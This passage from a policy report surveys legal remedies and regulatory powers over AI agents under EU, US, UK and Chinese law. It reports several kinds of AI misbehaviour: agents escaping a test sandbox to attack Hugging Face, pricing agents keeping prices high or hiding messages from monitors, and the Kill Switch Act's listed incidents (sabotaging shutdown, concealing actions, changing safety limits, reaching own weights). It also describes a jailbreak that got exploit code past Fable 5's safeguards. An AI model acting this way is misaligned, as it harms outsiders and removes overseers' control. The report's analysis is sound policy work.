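By 1 December, a federal judge had dismissed part of the amended complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

For now, in the western states the Ninth Circuit covers, a user's permission can protect an agent's developer from an anti-hacking claim if the agent works through the user's own device. That permission doesn't oblige the platform to let the agent in, and it could leave the user worse off. If the user is treated as the one accessing Amazon, Amazon can more easily argue that the user broke its terms, and might close the account.

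Platforms have some good reasons to object, since a store that can't recognise an agent will struggle to spot a stolen login. They also have commercial reasons. Amazon complained that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, while Perplexity said that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertising. A rule could let stores require agents to identify themselves, but not let stores turn them away merely for comparing prices. This would meet the security concern without shielding the $118 shoes from comparison with the $95 pair. No US court has adopted such a rule in this case.

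### When somebody else's agent makes the decision

A person affected by somebody else's agent has no direct way to stop it. For example, a lender's agent might refuse an applicant in the EU a €5,000 loan because another company's agent gave them a low credit score. The applicant chose neither agent and may know only the lender's name.

The applicant can start with Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article entitles them to a copy of their personal data and to information about where it came from and who received it. If the lender made a fully automated decision with a serious effect, the applicant can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The lender normally has one month to reply.

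In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what such an explanation requires. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to know, in understandable terms, which data had been used and how they affected the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh that claim against the customer's right to know.

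**Human review.** Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies can still make these decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the person has explicitly consented or when another law allows them. In the first two cases, the person can contest the decision, explain why they think it is wrong and demand that a human review it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier for companies to use.

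Consumers can sometimes use the right against a second company. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so the applicant could challenge the scoring company as well as the lender. If the scoring company bought data from a third firm, the applicant would need to send another request. Following a chain of five companies could take five months if each takes the full month to name the next.

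The outsider who bought the $118 shoes by hand would gain little from these rights. The pricing agent may not have used any of their personal data, and a few extra dollars for shoes is unlikely to count as a significant effect. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities suggests that personalised prices could count if they are high enough to effectively prevent someone from buying a product or service.

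**Explanation under the AI Act.** Article 86 entitles people to have the operator explain the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as credit scoring, but only if the person believes the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights and other EU law doesn't already give them the same right. It will probably help few people before December 2027, when the rules for those uses start.

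Article 85 is broader. Since August 2026, anyone with reason to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, even if the agent has not affected them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, so a complaint can concern a foreign operator. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 doesn't give the complainant a right to a decision or compensation.

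### How California compares

California generally allows automated decisions but gives people a right to opt out, whereas the GDPR restricts them unless an exception applies. California's rules cover important decisions about lending, housing, education, work and healthcare. Businesses that already automate such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

If a landlord's agent screens tenants, for example, the landlord must tell applicants in advance. An applicant can ask how the system works and how it affected the result. The landlord must also let applicants opt out, unless it offers an appeal to a person who has the knowledge and authority to overturn the decision. Merely approving whatever the software recommends doesn't count as human involvement.

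The five categories make it easier to tell whether the California rules apply, but they leave out the shoe purchase. The rules may not help many loan applicants either, because the state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by a federal financial privacy law. Those applicants can instead use federal credit law to ask for the specific reasons for a refusal.

EU and California privacy law differ more in enforcement. A person in the EU can sue a company for breaking the GDPR and claim compensation. California's law lets individuals sue mainly over data breaches, so a rejected tenant would usually have to persuade the state's privacy agency or attorney general to act.

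### Compensation when an agent causes damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive can help bystanders as well as users. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a defective agent turns up a heating system and starts a fire, an injured neighbour can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. People can also claim if an agent destroys their private data, such as family photos.

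The neighbour must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. That could be very hard with an agent, so courts can order the company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the neighbour can claim the full amount from any one of them. This deals with part of the many-hands problem, since the companies, not the neighbour, have to work out each one's share.

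But the Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a shopper who paid $118 for the wrong shoes or an applicant who didn't get a loan can't use it to claim compensation. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable. An agent already on the market by 9 December 2026 generally remains under the old rules unless a later change is large enough to make it a new product.

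### Can consumers discipline agents by leaving?

A user who can't win a legal claim can still stop using the agent. If enough people leave, the agent's provider loses money and has a reason to improve it. This works best when the failure is obvious and another service is easy to try. An app that orders unwanted shoes, for example, will probably lose customers quickly.

Changing apps works much less well against the referral deal. If the app costs the shopper an extra $23 on each of four purchases a year, the total is $92. That might be enough to justify changing, but the shopper never sees the cheaper offers and doesn't know there is a problem. Changing also means reconnecting accounts and losing what the old app has learned about the shopper's size and tastes. The GDPR lets users take the data they have provided, but not everything the company has inferred from it. The new app may also have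 the same bias if it runs on the same model.

People also can't avoid agents they don't know about. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system. A pricing agent that changes a number on a web page doesn't deal directly with the shopper, so shoppers are unlikely to learn about it through this rule.

Outsiders are in the weakest position because they can't cancel a service they never joined. Switching shops may not help either if the shops' pricing agents have all settled on similar prices. Some drivers in the German petrol study faced this problem.

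Companies that buy agents have more influence than individual shoppers. The analyst Liz Miller told Communications of the ACM that businesses should ask developers hard questions about training and governance before adopting their tools. A retailer that spends millions on software can insist on answers and write them into a contract. But it has less reason to ask whether its pricing agent raises prices too much, because it can profit from the increases.

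### Acting for many consumers at once

Consumer groups can bring cases that no individual would find worthwhile. The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved organisations ask a court to stop a company from breaking certain EU laws that protect consumers, including the GDPR and the AI Act. For this, they don't need to prove that anyone lost money or that the company was careless, or get each affected consumer to sign up. They can also seek refunds, although some countries require consumers to join that part of the case.

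The referral deal would be a good test. EU law on unfair commercial practices prohibits companies from hiding payments for higher placement in search results. A consumer group could argue that an assistant that looks at one paying retailer first does much the same thing. Courts have not yet tested whether they would treat the app's single choice as a search result. If one did, an order could change how the app chooses products for all its users in that country, which even many individual refunds might never do.

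Such an order still binds only the company in the case. The retailer could make a similar deal with another app, and a pricing firm abroad might ignore the ruling. The best target is therefore a company that many agents depend on, such as a pricing firm that serves dozens of shops. The group would have to show that this firm had itself broken one of the listed laws.

Consumers can act as a group to challenge many companies at once. Renters in the United States sued RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, and dozens of property companies that used it. They claimed that the companies had kept rents high by sharing private data through the software. By October 2025, 26 of the property companies had agreed to settlements worth more than $141 million in total.

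The claim depended on an alleged arrangement to share private data, but the shoe shops' pricing agents may have used only public prices and never communicated. That would make it much harder to show that their operators broke competition law. The EU's list of laws for representative actions also doesn't include its general ban on price-fixing. The shopper can return the $118 shoes, and a consumer group may be able to end the referral deal, but neither has a reliable way to make a network of independent pricing agents lower its prices.

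## What regulators can order under laws in force

A regulator can ban a product from a whole country, which no shopper or consumer group can do. But it has only the powers a law gives it, and most laws that cover AI let officials act against one company's model or system at a time. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the fullest set of these powers, although its requirement for a stop button on some agents doesn't apply yet. In the United States, the federal government used an export law to take two of the most advanced models offline in a single evening in June 2026.

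### The stop button in the AI Act

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them while they run. The operator's staff who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar.

An employee could approve the €5,000 loan that the lender's agent refused, or halt the agent before it reached the next applicant. The safe state matters because the agent may be partway through a task. If it has sent a borrower the money but not yet recorded the debt, it needs to record the debt or reverse the transfer before it stops. The article doesn't define a safe state, so each provider has to work out what it means for its own system.

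The button is for the operator's staff to use. A regulator can check that it exists and works, but Article 14 doesn't let the regulator press it, and the applicant has no button. The button also covers only the system that the provider supplied. If the lender's agent has passed the application to another company's scoring agent, the article doesn't require the lender's button to stop that agent too. Providers have some room to argue about the details, since they must build in oversight measures only "when technically feasible" and can leave others for the operator to set up.

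The duty was due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty now starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as credit scoring and recruitment. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, it starts on 2 August 2028.

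The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, notes that the amendment also clarifies a grace period for existing systems. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date generally stays outside the new duties until its design changes significantly. A provider can change how an agent behaves by swapping only its model, and providers and regulators will probably disagree about whether that is a significant design change.

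### Why many agents fall outside the high-risk class

The Act classifies systems mainly by purpose, so an agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, while one that ranks running shoes isn't, even if it has the same model, tools and permissions. How much an agent can do without supervision hardly affects its classification.

This approach spares the makers of systems such as recipe sorters a lot of paperwork, and an authority can usually tell what a system is for by reading its documentation. It works less well for general-purpose agents, because the user may decide an agent's purpose in a single sentence. It works worst for collective drift. For example, a retailer uses a pricing agent to set its own prices, and no document will state that the agent's purpose is to raise prices across the market together with the retailer's rivals.

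Splitting a task among agents can also take some of them out of the high-risk class. A system in one of the listed areas can be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and doesn't build profiles of people. In a chain of five recruitment agents, the one that rejects candidates would be high-risk, but the one that converts their CVs into a standard format might not be, even though its errors could also lead to a candidate being rejected.

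### How a national authority can ban a system

Since 2 August 2026, *Article 79* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) has allowed national authorities to remove AI systems that pose risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article could apply, for example, if a French authority in 2028 suspected a lender's agent of refusing loans to people because of their ethnic background.

1. The authority evaluates whether the agent complies with the Act. Because fundamental rights are at stake, it must also inform and work with the public body that protects them.
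2. If it finds a breach, it orders the company to fix the agent, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can't exceed 15 working days. It must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it issues the order, unless the matter is urgent.
3. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the agent in France and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
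4. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the agent breaks one of the Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other countries must take appropriate restrictive measures of their own. If somebody does object, the Commission decides, normally within six months of the original notification.

Three weeks seems a reasonable deadline for fixing a loan agent, but it would be far too long for agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in three days. The authority can set a shorter deadline only after it finds the problem and completes an evaluation.

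The procedure also gives authorities few grounds to act before December 2027, when the high-risk requirements start to apply. According to a recital (an explanatory note in the Act) reproduced by Springlex, the procedure is meant for high-risk systems, systems that break a prohibition, and systems that break the transparency rules and also present a risk. Until the high-risk requirements apply, authorities have to rely mainly on the prohibitions and the transparency rules. The Act prohibits manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, but an assistant that quietly steers a shopper to a pair of shoes costing $23 more is unlikely to meet that standard.

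Article 82, a less prominent provision, may be more useful against drift. It lets an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people or their rights. The authority wouldn't need to show that anybody had broken a rule, which is often difficult when agents cause harm together. But this power covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't apply to the pricing agents either.

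Other laws fill some of the gap. Under the GDPR, a national data protection authority can temporarily ban a company from processing personal data, regardless of how the AI Act classifies the company's system. Italy's authority did this to OpenAI in March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and an age check. The same power could stop a shopping assistant that misuses people's addresses, but not a pricing agent that reads only shop prices.

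### When the network crosses a border

Suppose a German employer's recruitment agent takes candidates from an Irish job site's agent and sends their CVs to a screening agent run by a company in Texas. All three agents are likely to be high-risk once the rules apply. If the German authority finds that the screening agent discriminates and that the problem extends beyond Germany, it must tell the Commission and the other EU countries. The Texan company then has to correct the agent everywhere in the EU.

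The provider can't avoid this by staying in Texas, since the Act also binds foreign providers. The German authority would struggle to inspect an office in Texas, but it could ban the screening agent from the German market and act against the employer for continuing to use it.

The case is harder when each agent is acceptable by itself and the discrimination comes from how the agents combine. Article 79 covers one system at a time. The German, Irish and French authorities can share information, but none can order all three companies to change their agents together.

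The AI Office can avoid some of this coordination, but only for the systems it supervises. If the Irish job site had built its agent on its own model, the Office could act on that agent across the whole EU, but national authorities would normally deal with the other two agents.

### What the Commission can require of a model's developer

The Commission can act on the model underneath an agent. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's edition, lets it request three kinds of measure from the developer of a general-purpose model:

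- steps to comply with the Act's basic duties for such models, for instance on documentation
- mitigation, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists ignoring such a request among the grounds for a fine. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer of one of the most capable models offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter.

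If evaluators found that a widely used model tends to give its credentials to other agents that ask for them, the Commission could ask the developer to train the model to stop. Every agent running on the updated version would then change at once, which no national authority could achieve as quickly by dealing with operators one by one. This approach would suit problems like the shared bias in the naming-game experiments, which came from how the model reacted to other copies of itself.

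Withdrawing the model would be the wrong remedy when a pricing firm has told its agent never to undercut a rival. The model is only following an instruction, and withdrawing it would disrupt thousands of unrelated businesses while the firm looked for another model.

Article 93 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In October 2026, the Commission was still reviewing answers to its first information requests, several steps before any recall.

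| Power | Whom it binds | Applies from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and stop function (Article 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| National correction, ban or recall (Article 79) | Providers, operators, importers and distributors | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% for most breaches, €35 million or 7% for prohibited practices |
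| Mitigation, restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |

For large companies, the higher of the two figures applies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* sets out the same levels. A company with worldwide sales of €20 billion could owe up to €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice. A fine that large should get the company's attention, but it comes long after the harm and doesn't stop an agent.

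### How the US took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The American case moved much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners that defend computer systems. Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department at 5.21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June.

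Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not bar Americans, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

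The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented a customer that sued the government. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy that Bloomberg had seen.

The government did not publish the order. It was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one this broad. Outsiders could only guess at the legal basis until Bloomberg published the text on 16 June.

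Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions the letter relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

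Neither fits well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere, including allies. It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user types a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown adds that the department had said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

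The government's best reply is probably that access can leak some of a model's capabilities through distillation, in which a foreign laboratory sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the US exclude finished software that someone could reverse-engineer with similar effort. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) is more sympathetic and considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

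Four members of the House of Representatives sent the department 12 questions on 18 June in their *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (Members of Congress, 2026). They asked what evidence there was, whether other models had the same capability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed a legal requirement for interagency review and public notice. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

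**Anthropic's objection.** Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon researchers had used the technique to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the exploit code. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process.

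This account comes from the company under the order, and Mayer Brown cites press reports of a more serious bypass. The letter gave no details that would let an outsider decide between the two accounts.

**The effect on customers.** Legion LegalTech, a start-up with staff in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June and claimed that every day without Fable 5 reduced its chances of survival (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for overlooked uses of the models in internal tools, autonomous agents and customer services, and to check their fallback settings, which determine what happens when a model is unavailable.

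Those settings limit what such an order can achieve. Suppose the pricing firm's agent ran on Fable 5 and its software switched to Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 became unavailable. On the evening of 12 June, the agent would have changed models and kept following its instruction never to undercut a rival. An agent without a fallback would have stopped, even if it had done nothing wrong.

On 26 June, the US Commerce Department let selected US organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes the second letter, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place". The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure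 the model had "alignment" with US interests.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warnings about jailbreaks. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that Legion dropped its case after access returned. That lawsuit therefore never settled whether the order was legal.

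The case is good evidence that a government can take a hosted model offline within hours and use the pressure to get a safeguard changed. It offers little evidence about drift, because the concern was that people would misuse Fable 5, and nobody claimed that the model or the agents running on it had departed from their instructions. The department never had to find the agents, work out what they were doing together or decide which should continue, because it could write to the one company that controlled the servers.

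### What California and New York can do

State laws on advanced AI give officials more information but little power to stop anything. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

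The attorney general can ask a court for up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer breaks its own published framework. This gives a company's promises some legal force. If a framework says that staff will halt a test when agents escape their restrictions, and they let it run, the state has grounds to sue. But a company can write a vaguer framework, and a fine of $1 million is small for a developer with billions in revenue. The law does not let any official order a model offline.

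Its definition of an incident is also narrow. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face would qualify, since it grew out of a test of hacking skills. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so inflated prices in a shoe market would fall far short.

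New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new state office will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law omits that ban, which would have been much closer to a power to intervene.

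For the pricing agents, an ordinary competition law is more promising than either of these. Since January 2026, California's AB 325 has prohibited companies from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. If several shoe shops used the same pricing firm under such an agreement, a court could order them to stop. The state would have to prove the agreement, so AB 325 would probably not help against agents that each learned separately to keep prices high.

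### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

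The accord helps mainly by giving someone inside each company the job of asking questions. It doesn't let officials inspect an agent or switch one off, and it doesn't bind the thousands of firms that build agents on these companies' models. If a company publicly claimed to follow the accord and didn't, the FTC could perhaps treat the claim as deceptive, but that would punish only the false claim and wouldn't stop the agent.

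### The United Kingdom and China

The UK has no general AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models with the developers' agreement and can't order developers to change anything. Regulators instead use their existing powers over companies. Since April 2025, under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide, without first going to court, that a company has broken consumer law. It can order the company to stop, require it to compensate customers and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

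In the referral deal, if the assistant company hides that a retailer pays for recommendations, the CMA could treat this as misleading and order the company to change the agent's instructions. It wouldn't have to show that the agent was high-risk or that anyone was in danger. The data protection regulator can also order a company to stop processing personal data, with as little as 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. Neither power helps much when every company in the network has followed the law.

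China gives its officials wider discretion. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. Providers must also restrict or cut off users who use the service for illegal activities. Officials can inspect a service and ask how its algorithm works and where its training data came from. They can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious, and they can have foreign services blocked.

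Chinese officials also apply a much broader standard. The Measures require generated content to uphold "core socialist values", so an official can act against a service because its output departs from values that the state has defined. A British regulator would have to point to a particular law on, say, consumers or data. Separate Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, prohibit sellers from using algorithms to charge people unreasonably different prices based on their habits. These rules would cover an agent that charged a loyal customer $118 and a new one $95, but not obviously agents that charged everyone $118. The 2023 Measures don't apply to agents that a company uses internally without offering them to the public.

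## The shutdown power proposed in the US Congress

The US Commerce Department took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 under an export law that wasn't written for that purpose. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a shutdown power specifically for AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after certain incidents. It had not become law by early December.

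### Which companies the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power needed to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

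The revenue test may also leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. If the test counts each model separately, the bill could not have covered Anthropic's work on Fable 5 before January 2027. Counting revenue from the whole Claude service would make more sense, but the bill doesn't clearly require this. The Secretary could settle the question, because the bill requires updated definitions within 90 days of becoming law and every year after that.

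### What those companies would have to do

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules. Each company would need the technical ability to:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a serious incident, or of breaking the law or the terms of service
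- shut the system down

CISA would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. If a model's internet access had caused the trouble, disabling only that access would let a hospital keep using the model to summarise patient notes.

The bill doesn't explicitly require companies to rehearse a shutdown. It also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed in an emergency because of a software bug could try to rely on this exception.

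### When the Secretary could order a shutdown

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that one of four "covered incidents" had occurred:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
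- It escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Conduct during "red-teaming or other structured testing" doesn't count. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws.

Only one of the four incidents requires someone to have been harmed, so a model that hid a single harmless action from a monitor could meet the test. However, the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Before issuing it, the Secretary must also consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

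A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this, for instance by inspecting the company's premises, and report to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order.

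Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, or about $55 million a day, the higher fine would cost more than a third of its revenue for as long as it refused to comply.

Companies would also have to report a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the Medicare intrusion had counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it to the US government by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed the Australian government. The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia.

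Users would learn about a shutdown order but have no right to petition for or against one. A small retailer whose agent stopped working couldn't use the bill's appeal process to ask for an exemption, and a shopper harmed by an agent couldn't make the Secretary consider a shutdown. Either could write to the Secretary, who would not have to reply.

### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

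OpenAI could reasonably argue that the bill would not cover the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

OpenAI could also argue that the agents had pursued the goal it gave them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that, by most accounts, the system "was directed to do something, and then did it".

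The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's live systems were not part of a controlled environment, and OpenAI had meant its agents to have no internet access. Once the agents got out, they were acting outside the test and pursuing something OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI might answer that "other structured testing" doesn't have to take place in a controlled environment, since the bill doesn't define that term.

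The bill may apply to the model even though it is unreleased. A company must offer a system to third parties to count as a covered company, but the definition of a covered system has no such requirement. OpenAI sells access to other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a small share of the agents. If those sales make OpenAI a covered company, the bill arguably applies to any system it owns that cost enough to develop, released or not.

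The government's reading seems better, because under the other reading a company could avoid an order by calling a dangerous run a test. But a court could accept either, and Congress could remove the doubt by stating that an attack on an outsider's computers is never part of a test. The bill fits the attack poorly because it was written before the attack became public. The copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

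An order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because the attack ended a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. A later order could still have preserved evidence and stopped similar tests.

### Small agents and obedient agents

The thresholds would probably exclude a network of small agents. Suppose 1,000 unaffiliated firms each run an agent on an open-weight model that cost $5 million to train, and each earns $1 million a year from it. Together they earn $1 billion, but the bill combines revenue only among affiliated companies. The model's training cost is also far below the bill's threshold.

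A larger open-weight model could cost more than $100 million. A cloud company that ran it for customers and earned enough from it might then fall under the bill and have to stop the copies on its own computers, but someone running a copy at home would not. When CISA updates the definitions, it would have to consider how developers release their models' weights, so it might extend the rules. But a developer still couldn't switch off a copy it doesn't control.

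Two other proposals deal more directly with such agents, though neither would give an official the power to shut them down. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which NIST would write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would create grounds for suing operators and developers over hacking by agents.

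The bill may not cover agents that do what their operator wants. If pricing agents added $23 to each of 4.4 million pairs of shoes, shoppers would lose just over $100 million, enough to reach the bill's damage threshold. But the pricing firm wanted higher margins, so the conduct was not unintended. A lawyer might argue that the bill still applies, because it says unintended by "a developer or operator" and the model's developer never wanted this. On that reading, the bill would cover almost any case in which a customer misused a model and did enough damage, which may be more than its sponsors meant.

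The Secretary would have a clearer case if another listed event occurred, such as the agents hiding their messages from a monitor. The order could then require the model's developer to suspend the pricing firm's account without affecting the model's other users. But the order would address the concealment, not the prices, which might stay high after the firm had corrected the concealment.

### What California tried in 2024

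California nearly adopted a shutdown requirement two years earlier. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version under the developer's control.

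The shutdown duty in SB 1047 would have started earlier than the one in H.R. 9917, which applies only to companies that already have customers and revenue. A developer would have needed the switch before its model could do anything. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off customers who used enough computing power to train such a model. But it gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, so the state would have had to ask a court for one.

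Newsom objected that the bill judged models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the thresholds in H.R. 9917, as the network of 1,000 small firms shows. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, won election to the House in November 2026, so he will be able to take part in the federal debate.

### The FRONTIER Act

Another House bill is meant to identify dangerous models before an incident. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, in July. It would create an office in the Commerce Department to license independent verification organisations. A developer would have to hire one if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

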